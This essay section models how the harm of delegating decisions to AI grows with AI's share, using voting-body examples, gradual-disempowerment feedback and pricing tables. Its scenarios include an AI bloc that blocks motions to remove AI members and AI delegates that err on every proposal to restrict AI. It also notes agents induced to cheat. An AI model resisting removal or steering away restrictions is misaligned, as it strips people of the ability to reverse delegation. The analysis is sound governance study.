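If each AI system votes as the human it replaced would have voted, outcomes don't change however many seats AI holds. Even AI systems that vote at random do much less harm if they vote independently. With 20 such systems, the body goes against the majority of its 81 humans on 14 per cent of motions, as it would with 20 other people voting at random. The figure rises to 49 per cent if the 20 systems vote as a bloc.

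A small amount of correlation is enough to make a large difference. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the votes of any two AI systems, which is 0 if they vote independently and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the AI systems' combined lead (their yes votes minus their no votes) is

$$k+k(k-1)\rho$$

For 20 AI systems, this variance is 20 when $\rho$ is 0 and 400 when $\rho$ is 1. The variance for the 81 independent humans is 81, which the AI systems match at a correlation of only 0.16. At that correlation, two AI systems agree on 58 per cent of motions, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

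Correlation could be much higher if many seats used the same model, as when Ezaki and colleagues' agents crowded onto one road after reading the same message. Counting AI seats without checking which models they use could therefore miss most of the harm. Requiring different models for different seats would lower the correlation only to the extent that those models disagreed.

Correlation between the humans' votes also matters. Suppose 40 of the humans always vote together as a party, while the others still vote independently. An AI bloc of 20 seats now has a winning margin of less than 0.001 instead of 0.97, because the party almost always gets the few extra votes it needs. With 30 AI seats the margin is 0.04, with 40 it is 0.50, and with 50 it is almost 1. By the same measure, the early seats were the most harmful when all the humans voted independently, but the curve is now S-shaped and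 the first 20 seats add almost no harm.

Leech and Leech likewise found that two large blocs of similar size greatly weaken each other, while the larger dominates if their sizes differ. Real voters are also less random than the people in the illustration. Under random voting, the spread of the average vote shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, but the statistician Andrew Gelman and his coauthors point out that this does not hold in more general models. To know the marginal harm of another AI seat, an official would need voting records for both the people and the AI systems.

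Outside voting bodies, too, harm may depend on how many participants use AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, modelled participants in an electricity grid. They found that AI could make the grid less efficient if enough participants used it, but only if their actions were unrestricted and clearly inefficient decisions were possible. In that model, limiting what AI users can do may prevent the harm without limiting their number.

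### When losses of influence reinforce each other

People influence governments through more than their votes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments heed people partly because they need citizens to work and pay taxes, and need police, soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. States also needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schooling and extend political rights. If AI systems did most of this work and their profits supplied most of the tax revenue, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

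Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. These states can act more independently of their citizens and can use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. The comparison supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its shape. Even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

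Losses in the economy, culture and politics could then reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion so that they can replace more. Remedies can move the problem from one of these areas to another. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, it gains economic leverage over them just as they lose their leverage as taxpayers. A state that protects people from harmful AI-made culture gains power over what they see and believe.

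It's tempting to conclude that this feedback must make harm convex, but feedback of constant strength only multiplies the harm. Suppose that an AI share of $a$ directly removes a fraction $0.3a$ of people's influence, and that each unit of lost influence causes a further loss of $s$ units. The total loss $L$ is then

$$L=0.3a+sL,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{0.3a}{1-s}$$

If $s$ stays the same, this is a straight line. The curve steepens only if the feedback gets stronger as the AI share grows. The table compares a constant $s$ of 0.7 with one that rises in proportion to the AI share, $s=0.7a$. All the numbers are invented.

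| AI share | Influence lost, constant feedback | Influence lost, strengthening feedback | Marginal loss, strengthening feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 7 per cent | 0.41 |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 23 per cent | 0.71 |
| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 55 per cent | 1.55 |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 3.33 |

The marginal loss is the number of percentage points of influence lost for each additional percentage point of AI share. It is always 1 with constant feedback, but with strengthening feedback it is below 1 until the AI share reaches about 65 per cent and above 1 after that.

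Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect strengthening feedback. They think that people and institutions will have growing incentives to use influence in one area to gain it in another, and that people who have already lost influence will be less able to resist. They also present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, people's early experience of delegating work to AI would be a misleading guide to what comes later. But these are arguments about mechanisms, and nobody has estimated $s$ at any AI share.

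*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that the damage starts much sooner. On its account, using AI inside an institution immediately gives the institution a "half-life", because AI systems undermine expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from each other. Harm would be concave if most of that damage came with the first few systems. But a half-life describes decline over time, so the claim doesn't establish whether a second AI system would do more or less harm than the first.

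The feedback might also slow itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But developing AI requires working supply chains, courts and research institutions. If the same process weakened them, AI might spread more slowly, and the curve could flatten before people had lost all their influence.

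### Handing decisions to well-aligned AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, disputes the feedback argument's assumption that people lose control as their role in decisions declines. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI systems aligned with human interests could make better decisions for them. Handing over decisions could then "increase our effective control of the situation", and refusing could be a grave mistake.

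Suppose 56 of the voting body's 101 members would support a bill if they had time to study it, but each member has a 30 per cent chance of voting against her own considered view. If their mistakes are independent, the bill passes about 68 per cent of the time. If every member instead uses an AI delegate with a 5 per cent chance of getting her view wrong, the bill passes about 99 per cent of the time. In this example, raising the AI share of votes from zero to 100 per cent means the members get what the majority wants more often.

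If all the delegates use the same model and make their mistakes on the same motions, the bill passes 95 per cent of the time, which is still much better than 68 per cent. But the mistakes might not be random. If the 5 per cent of motions that the delegates get wrong included every proposal to restrict AI, members could be satisfied with nearly all the delegates' decisions and still be unable to take back control.

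Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully, so the two sides agree on part of the remedy, but they disagree about whether aligning individual systems would be enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the economy and the state as a whole could serve people less and less even if each AI system did just what its company or ministry wanted. On the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, one commenter on the paper doubts that this would happen if alignment added little to the cost of AI, but does worry that AI could help a few people seize much more power.

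Much of the dispute depends on who would own the wealth. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people would still own capital even if they no longer earned wages, and governments could tax at more than 50 per cent any income that AI systems kept. But the same work acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own much capital. Everyone else would depend on a government willing to collect the tax and share it out, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that willingness to weaken. They also cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

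The reply therefore argues more convincingly that some people would keep control than that most would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence to a small elite. It guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This may not be much comfort to a citizen outside the elite, because in either case she is excluded from what has become, in RAND's terms, a very small decisive coalition.

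People can also disagree about whether good outcomes are enough. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* defines disempowerment as people, or the values they endorse, losing causal influence over decisions. By this definition, a faithful delegate does not disempower the member it votes for, because its vote changes when she changes her mind. A system that votes for whatever it judges best for her may disempower her, even if its judgement is excellent. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even systems that do what people intend can gradually restrict people's choices, because the solutions the systems favour influence what people later choose. This argument is theoretical, and its force depends on how strongly real AI systems steer their users.

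A gradual problem also leaves time to respond. People will understand it better once it has begun, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it. This is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but it assumes that people will notice the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small reductions in human control might go undetected until people had ceded authority, much as a lake can pass its tipping point unnoticed.

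RAND suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each AI system handles. Override rates are hard to interpret on their own, because they fall both when the AI improves and when people stop checking it. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models would affect human decision-making in different settings.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Under one such rule, a motion in the 101-seat body would need a majority of the human members as well as 51 votes overall. An AI bloc could then never pass a motion that most of the humans opposed, but a bloc of 51 could still block every motion, including one to remove the AI members. To keep the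 power to reverse a delegation, the humans would need a rule that let them pass that motion with their votes alone.

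## The price of one more delegated decision at different AI shares

Let $s$ be the AI share of a society's decisions. Let $H(s)$ be the harm that this share does each year to collective human control, meaning people's joint ability to direct decisions and to take them back. The units are such that $H(0)=0$ and $H(1)=1$, so complete delegation does one unit of harm a year. If the society makes $N$ decisions a year, one more delegated decision raises the share by $1/N$, and its price is

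$$\frac{H'(s)}{N}$$

Nobody has estimated $H$ for any society. The formula also gives every decision equal weight, so choosing a film counts as much as choosing a judge. Weighting decisions by importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

### Four possible curves

In the 101-seat voting body, the curve's shape depended on which loss of control was measured, so the table gives $H'(s)$ for four possible curves. Dividing an entry by $N$ gives the harm added by delegating one more decision.

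| Harm curve | 5 per cent AI share | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, $s$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quadratic, $s^2$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Square root, $\sqrt{s}$ | 2.24 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| S-curve, $\dfrac{s^2}{s^2+(1-s)^2}$ | 0.12 | 0.96 | 2.0 | 0.69 |

Every curve rises from 0 to 1, so the price in every row averages 1 over the whole range. A government that knew the harm of complete delegation but not the curve might charge that average at every share. The next table shows this fixed charge divided by the correct price, so a value of 2 means the charge is twice what it should be.

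| Harm curve | 5 per cent AI share | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quadratic | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Square root | 0.45 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| S-curve | 8.6 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 1.4 |

Suppose a country makes a billion decisions a year and would pay $50 billion a year to avoid the harm of delegating them all to AI. The fixed charge is then $50 per delegated decision. On the quadratic curve, delegating one more decision at a 5 per cent share does $5 of harm, but a bank that would save $20 by delegating it won't, because the charge is higher than the saving. At an 80 per cent share, one more does $80 of harm, but a bank that would save $60 will still delegate it and pay the charge.

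A price set at the expected harm depends on the odds given to each of the four curves. Someone with no idea which curve is right might give them equal odds, though no evidence supports doing so. The price would then be 0.86 at a share of 5 per cent, 0.87 at 25 per cent, 1.18 at 50 per cent and 0.96 at 80 per cent, all close to the fixed charge. With a 70 per cent chance of the quadratic curve and 10 per cent for each of the others, the price rises from 0.41 at a 5 per cent share to 1.35 at 80 per cent.

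### Delegations that last

A bank that dismisses its loan officers delegates their decisions to AI every year from then on. The price of such a lasting delegation depends on the whole future path of AI's share of decisions, just as the price of a tonne of carbon dioxide depends on the future path of emissions.

Suppose the AI share rises steadily from 20 to 80 per cent over 30 years. The average price over that period is the rise in $H$ divided by the rise in the share. On the quadratic curve, this is $(0.64-0.04)/0.6 = 1.0$, two and a half times today's price.

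| Harm curve | Price at a 20 per cent share | Average price as the share rises to 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quadratic | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Square root | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| S-curve | 0.69 | 1.47 |

On the square-root curve, today's price is too high for a lasting delegation because most of the harm comes early. On the S-curve, the price is the same at the start and end of the 30 years. But today's price is less than half of what it should be, because most of the harm comes in between, as the share passes through the steep middle of the curve.

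On the quadratic curve, delegating one decision a year for 30 years adds 30 units of harm, in the table's units, while multiplying today's marginal harm by 30 gives only 12. The first ten years add 6 units, the next ten add 10 and the last ten add 14. A bank that signs a ten-year contract therefore commits to a fifth of the 30-year harm, and has to weigh a higher marginal harm each time it renews.

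Discounting reduces the total but leaves much of the gap. At 3 per cent a year, the 30 years come to 18, compared with 7.9 at today's price. It's also unclear whether 3 per cent is a suitable rate. Economists discount money partly because they expect people to get richer, but richer people have no obvious reason to care less about controlling their institutions.

The chance that a delegated decision is later taken back reduces its expected harm, much as the decay of carbon dioxide in the air reduces the harm from an emission. If such delegations end at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected harm over 30 years on the quadratic curve falls from 30 to 7, without any discounting. This assumes that taking a decision back ends its harm. With hysteresis, the harm may continue, for instance if the bank can no longer find anyone who knows how to judge a loan.

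Reversal may also be hard to evaluate. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that developers who want clean training data can keep old records or commission new human work, but AI has already influenced the behaviour of the people who produce the new work. A bank that wanted to compare its AI system with unaided human judgement after 30 years would have a similar problem, because its remaining loan officers might have learned the job from the system's recommendations.

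### If someone else would have delegated anyway

A bank might argue that its choice makes little difference, because an applicant it turned away would go to a rival that uses AI. If that would happen four times in five, keeping one decision with a person lowers the expected number of delegated decisions by only 0.2. On the quadratic curve at a 20 per cent AI share, the price of delegating that decision then falls from 0.40 to 0.08.

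The harm also depends on timing. If a rival would have delegated the same decisions two years later, the bank only brings the delegation forward, and the harm it causes totals 0.88 rather than 30.

Competition can also raise the price. If each delegated decision leads rivals to delegate another half a decision on average, and those delegations have the same effect, the first one adds two in total, including itself, so its price should double. A bank that cites its rivals as a reason for a low price should therefore ask how many of them would delegate more in response to its own delegation.

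A regulator writing one rule for every bank can't count less harm because rivals would take over the decisions, since the rule covers those rivals too. If 100 banks each excuse themselves because the others would delegate anyway, each may be right about its own choice, but together they still cause all the harm.

### Measures of the present AI share

Using any of these tables requires a value for $s$. The most detailed published figure of this kind describes a single company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing power, how much of their research and development (R&D) is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents.

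According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above the fourth level, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None was at the sixth level, where no person takes part.

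The AI share of this company's R&D is therefore 0, 26 or over 90 per cent, depending on how much human involvement a delegated task can include. If harm within the company followed the quadratic curve, the marginal harm of delegating a task would be 0, 0.52 or at least 1.8.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude models then studied how the work was done and rated how automated it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses: there is no standard method, and AI is judging work that AI did.

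In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a precise estimate of the speed-up wouldn't give the share of decisions delegated to AI, since AI could do many tasks that were never holding the research up.

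The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also reports that Anthropic's coding agent made 4.5 per cent of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. According to Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, automation made up 77 per cent of business uses of Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model, and about half of uses on the company's chat website.

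| What the measure counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| R&D tasks at Anthropic that Claude led, August 2026 | 26 per cent |
| Code at Anthropic that Claude wrote, mid-2026 | about 80 per cent |
| Public commits on GitHub made by Claude Code, mid-2026 | 4.5 per cent |
| Business uses of Claude through the API that follow an automation pattern, 2025 | 77 per cent |

According to Poleg in *AI at Work*, automation in the last row covers conversations in which a user hands over a task outright or only reports results back to the model. Poleg warns against applying such figures to all workers or AI systems. The figure is the percentage of Claude uses that are automated, so a company that asks Claude for one thing a year and automates it would score 100 per cent.

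The US Census Bureau covers a far wider population by asking a large sample of American firms whether they use AI, but its result is the share of firms that do. A shop that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot can count the same as an insurer that settles its claims with AI. If all firms in a country were the same size and a fifth of them used AI, each for 5 per cent of its decisions, AI would make only 1 per cent of all the firms' decisions.

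Surveys of individuals have a similar problem. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define delegation as adopting an AI system's answer in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Skipping the doctor because of a chatbot's answer about a symptom may count as delegation, but merely asking the chatbot doesn't. They find that most studies measure willingness to use AI or self-reported use rather than observed reliance, so nobody can yet say how common delegation is.

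This definition would also change the workplace figures. It counts a decision as delegated if a supervisor approves whatever the system proposes, regardless of her job title, but not if someone reads an AI system's draft closely and rejects half of it.

### Why none of these is society's AI share

Each figure covers one company, product or type of user, and none covers decisions in courts, families, elections or most workplaces. Calculating a total would require a list of the decisions a society makes, and no such list exists. Economists who study automation often rely on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks they involve. When Epoch AI drew up a similar list for AI research alone, it called the result a first attempt and asked readers to point out missing tasks.

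AI's share also varies greatly with the unit counted. Mint reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that automated monitoring escalated only about 50 cases a week to people. If the company's staff made ten million decisions that month, AI's share by count would be 99 per cent, compared with the 26 per cent for the same company and month. Most of the agents' decisions were probably small steps within a task that a person had chosen.

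The same difficulty arises with code. One guess, in a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic itself has called lines of code a poor proxy for output.

AI also changes which decisions get made. One reader of Redwood Research's blog objects to measuring the fraction of work done by AI for this reason. Suppose people make 100 decisions a day and AI systems start making 900 new ones, such as adjusting the lights in every room of an office. The AI share goes from zero to 90 per cent, although people still make all the original 100 decisions. The formula at the start of this section keeps $N$ fixed, so applying it here would show a large loss of control.

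Even a perfect count of delegated decisions might not be enough to determine the harm. As with the voting bloc, a fifth of decisions made by one AI system may do much more harm than a fifth spread over many different systems. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect the uniformity of AI-influenced decisions to depend on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how much the models adapt to each user, and how closely people follow the advice. A society would need to track these factors as well as $s$.

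### When the first delegations help

So far $H$ has risen from zero, but a few AI systems might strengthen people's control. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review evidence of this in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. In one experiment, adding a few bots that behaved randomly helped people in a network coordinate. In another, groups had to reach a joint target or risk losing money, and they succeeded more often when members chose or programmed agents to play for them. The agents may have helped by committing members to a plan that they couldn't abandon in irritation at what others did.

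A more direct example is a simulation of budget votes in which AI delegates learned how absent citizens usually voted and then voted on their behalf. The results matched those of a full turnout, and minorities got their way more often. A society with low turnout might gain control over its budget by delegating absent citizens' votes.

The same review describes drawbacks of delegation. The gains in the target game were unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves. Other experiments found that delegation made people more likely to cheat, particularly when they could get the agent to cheat without explicitly asking it to.

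Suppose that harm follows $H(s)=1.5s^2-0.5s$, which still reaches 1 at complete delegation but starts with a benefit. Negative numbers in the table are benefits.

| AI share | Total harm | Average harm | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | −0.02 | −0.43 | −0.35 |
| 17 per cent | −0.04 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 25 per cent | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 33 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80 per cent | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.90 |

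When AI makes between 17 and 33 per cent of decisions, people have more control than they would without AI, but each additional decision they delegate reduces that control. An official who asked only whether AI had been good for democracy so far would conclude that it had and keep encouraging its use.

At a 5 per cent share, the correct price is negative, so by Pigou's reasoning delegation should be subsidised. The subsidy should go only to delegations that end while the share is still low, because one that lasts while the share rises steadily from 5 to 80 per cent has a positive average price of 0.78.

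Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites studies in which AI raised productivity by 14 to 15 per cent in customer support and 26 per cent in software development. A business can weigh such gains against the price of delegating one more decision, but they don't lower that price unless they also help people direct or reverse decisions.

### Too early to matter?

On the quadratic curve, a decision delegated at a 5 per cent share has a marginal harm of 0.10, a sixteenth of the marginal harm at 80 per cent. An early delegation is nearly harmless on this curve if it soon ends. The first 5 per cent of decisions together do only 0.25 per cent of the harm of complete delegation.

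On the square-root curve, the first 5 per cent of decisions delegated to AI cause 22 per cent of the total harm. Early experience may not show which curve a society is on. At a 5 per cent share, marginal harm is almost the same on the quadratic curve (0.10) and the S-curve (0.12), but at 50 per cent it is twice as high on the S-curve.

The inference also fails for delegations that last. Suppose a decision is delegated when AI's share is 5 per cent and stays delegated while the share rises steadily to 80 per cent. On the quadratic curve, its marginal harm averages 0.85 over that period, more than eight times its marginal harm on the first day.

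Harm in this model depends on how many decisions AI makes now, not on the order in which people delegated them. Once AI's share reaches 80 per cent, taking back a decision delegated when the share was 5 per cent reduces harm by 1.6, as much as taking back the most recent one. Early adopters therefore can't claim that their decisions will always add less harm than later ones, just as neither owner of two petrol stations with pricing software can say that the other caused the higher margins.

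### Too late to matter?

On the S-curve in the first table, the harm from one more delegated decision falls from 2.0 at a 50 per cent AI share to 0.69 at 80 per cent, and keeps falling towards zero. Someone might draw the opposite conclusion from these figures, that most of the damage is done and further delegations hardly matter.

On that curve, going from 80 per cent to complete delegation adds only 0.06 to the total harm. On the quadratic curve it adds 0.36, and the last decisions delegated add the most harm. The claim that it's too late therefore depends on both the curve and the society's place on it, and nobody knows either.

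A large reversal can also remove a lot of harm even when one more decision adds little. Cutting the share from 80 to 20 per cent on the S-curve removes 0.88 units of harm, or 1.47 per unit of share, which is more than twice the marginal harm at 80 per cent. The first few decisions taken back would seem to achieve little, as in the dirty city. With hysteresis, the society might have to go below 20 per cent to remove as much harm.

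Control might instead disappear all at once, at a threshold whose position nobody knows. If crossing it causes one unit of harm, $H(s)$ can be read as the probability that the threshold lies at or below $s$. The prices in the first table apply only if people wouldn't notice that they had crossed it. If people can tell that they still have control, the price becomes $H'(s)/(1-H(s))$, by the same reasoning as for the 100 drawers.

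| Harm curve | Price at 80 per cent, if a crossing would go unnoticed | Price at 80 per cent, if people know they still have control |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Quadratic | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Square root | 0.56 | 5.3 |
| S-curve | 0.69 | 11.8 |

On the S-curve, the price is 17 times as high when people know they still have control. But the prices in the last column assume that a threshold exists. If there is only an even chance of one, the S-curve price when people know they still have control falls from 11.8 to 0.65. The right price at a high share also depends heavily on whether people can test their control, for example by trying to take some decisions back from AI systems.

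If such a test failed and the loss were permanent, one more delegated decision would do no further harm to collective control. It could still do other harm. An applicant wrongly refused a loan is equally badly off whether AI makes 5 or 80 per cent of decisions.
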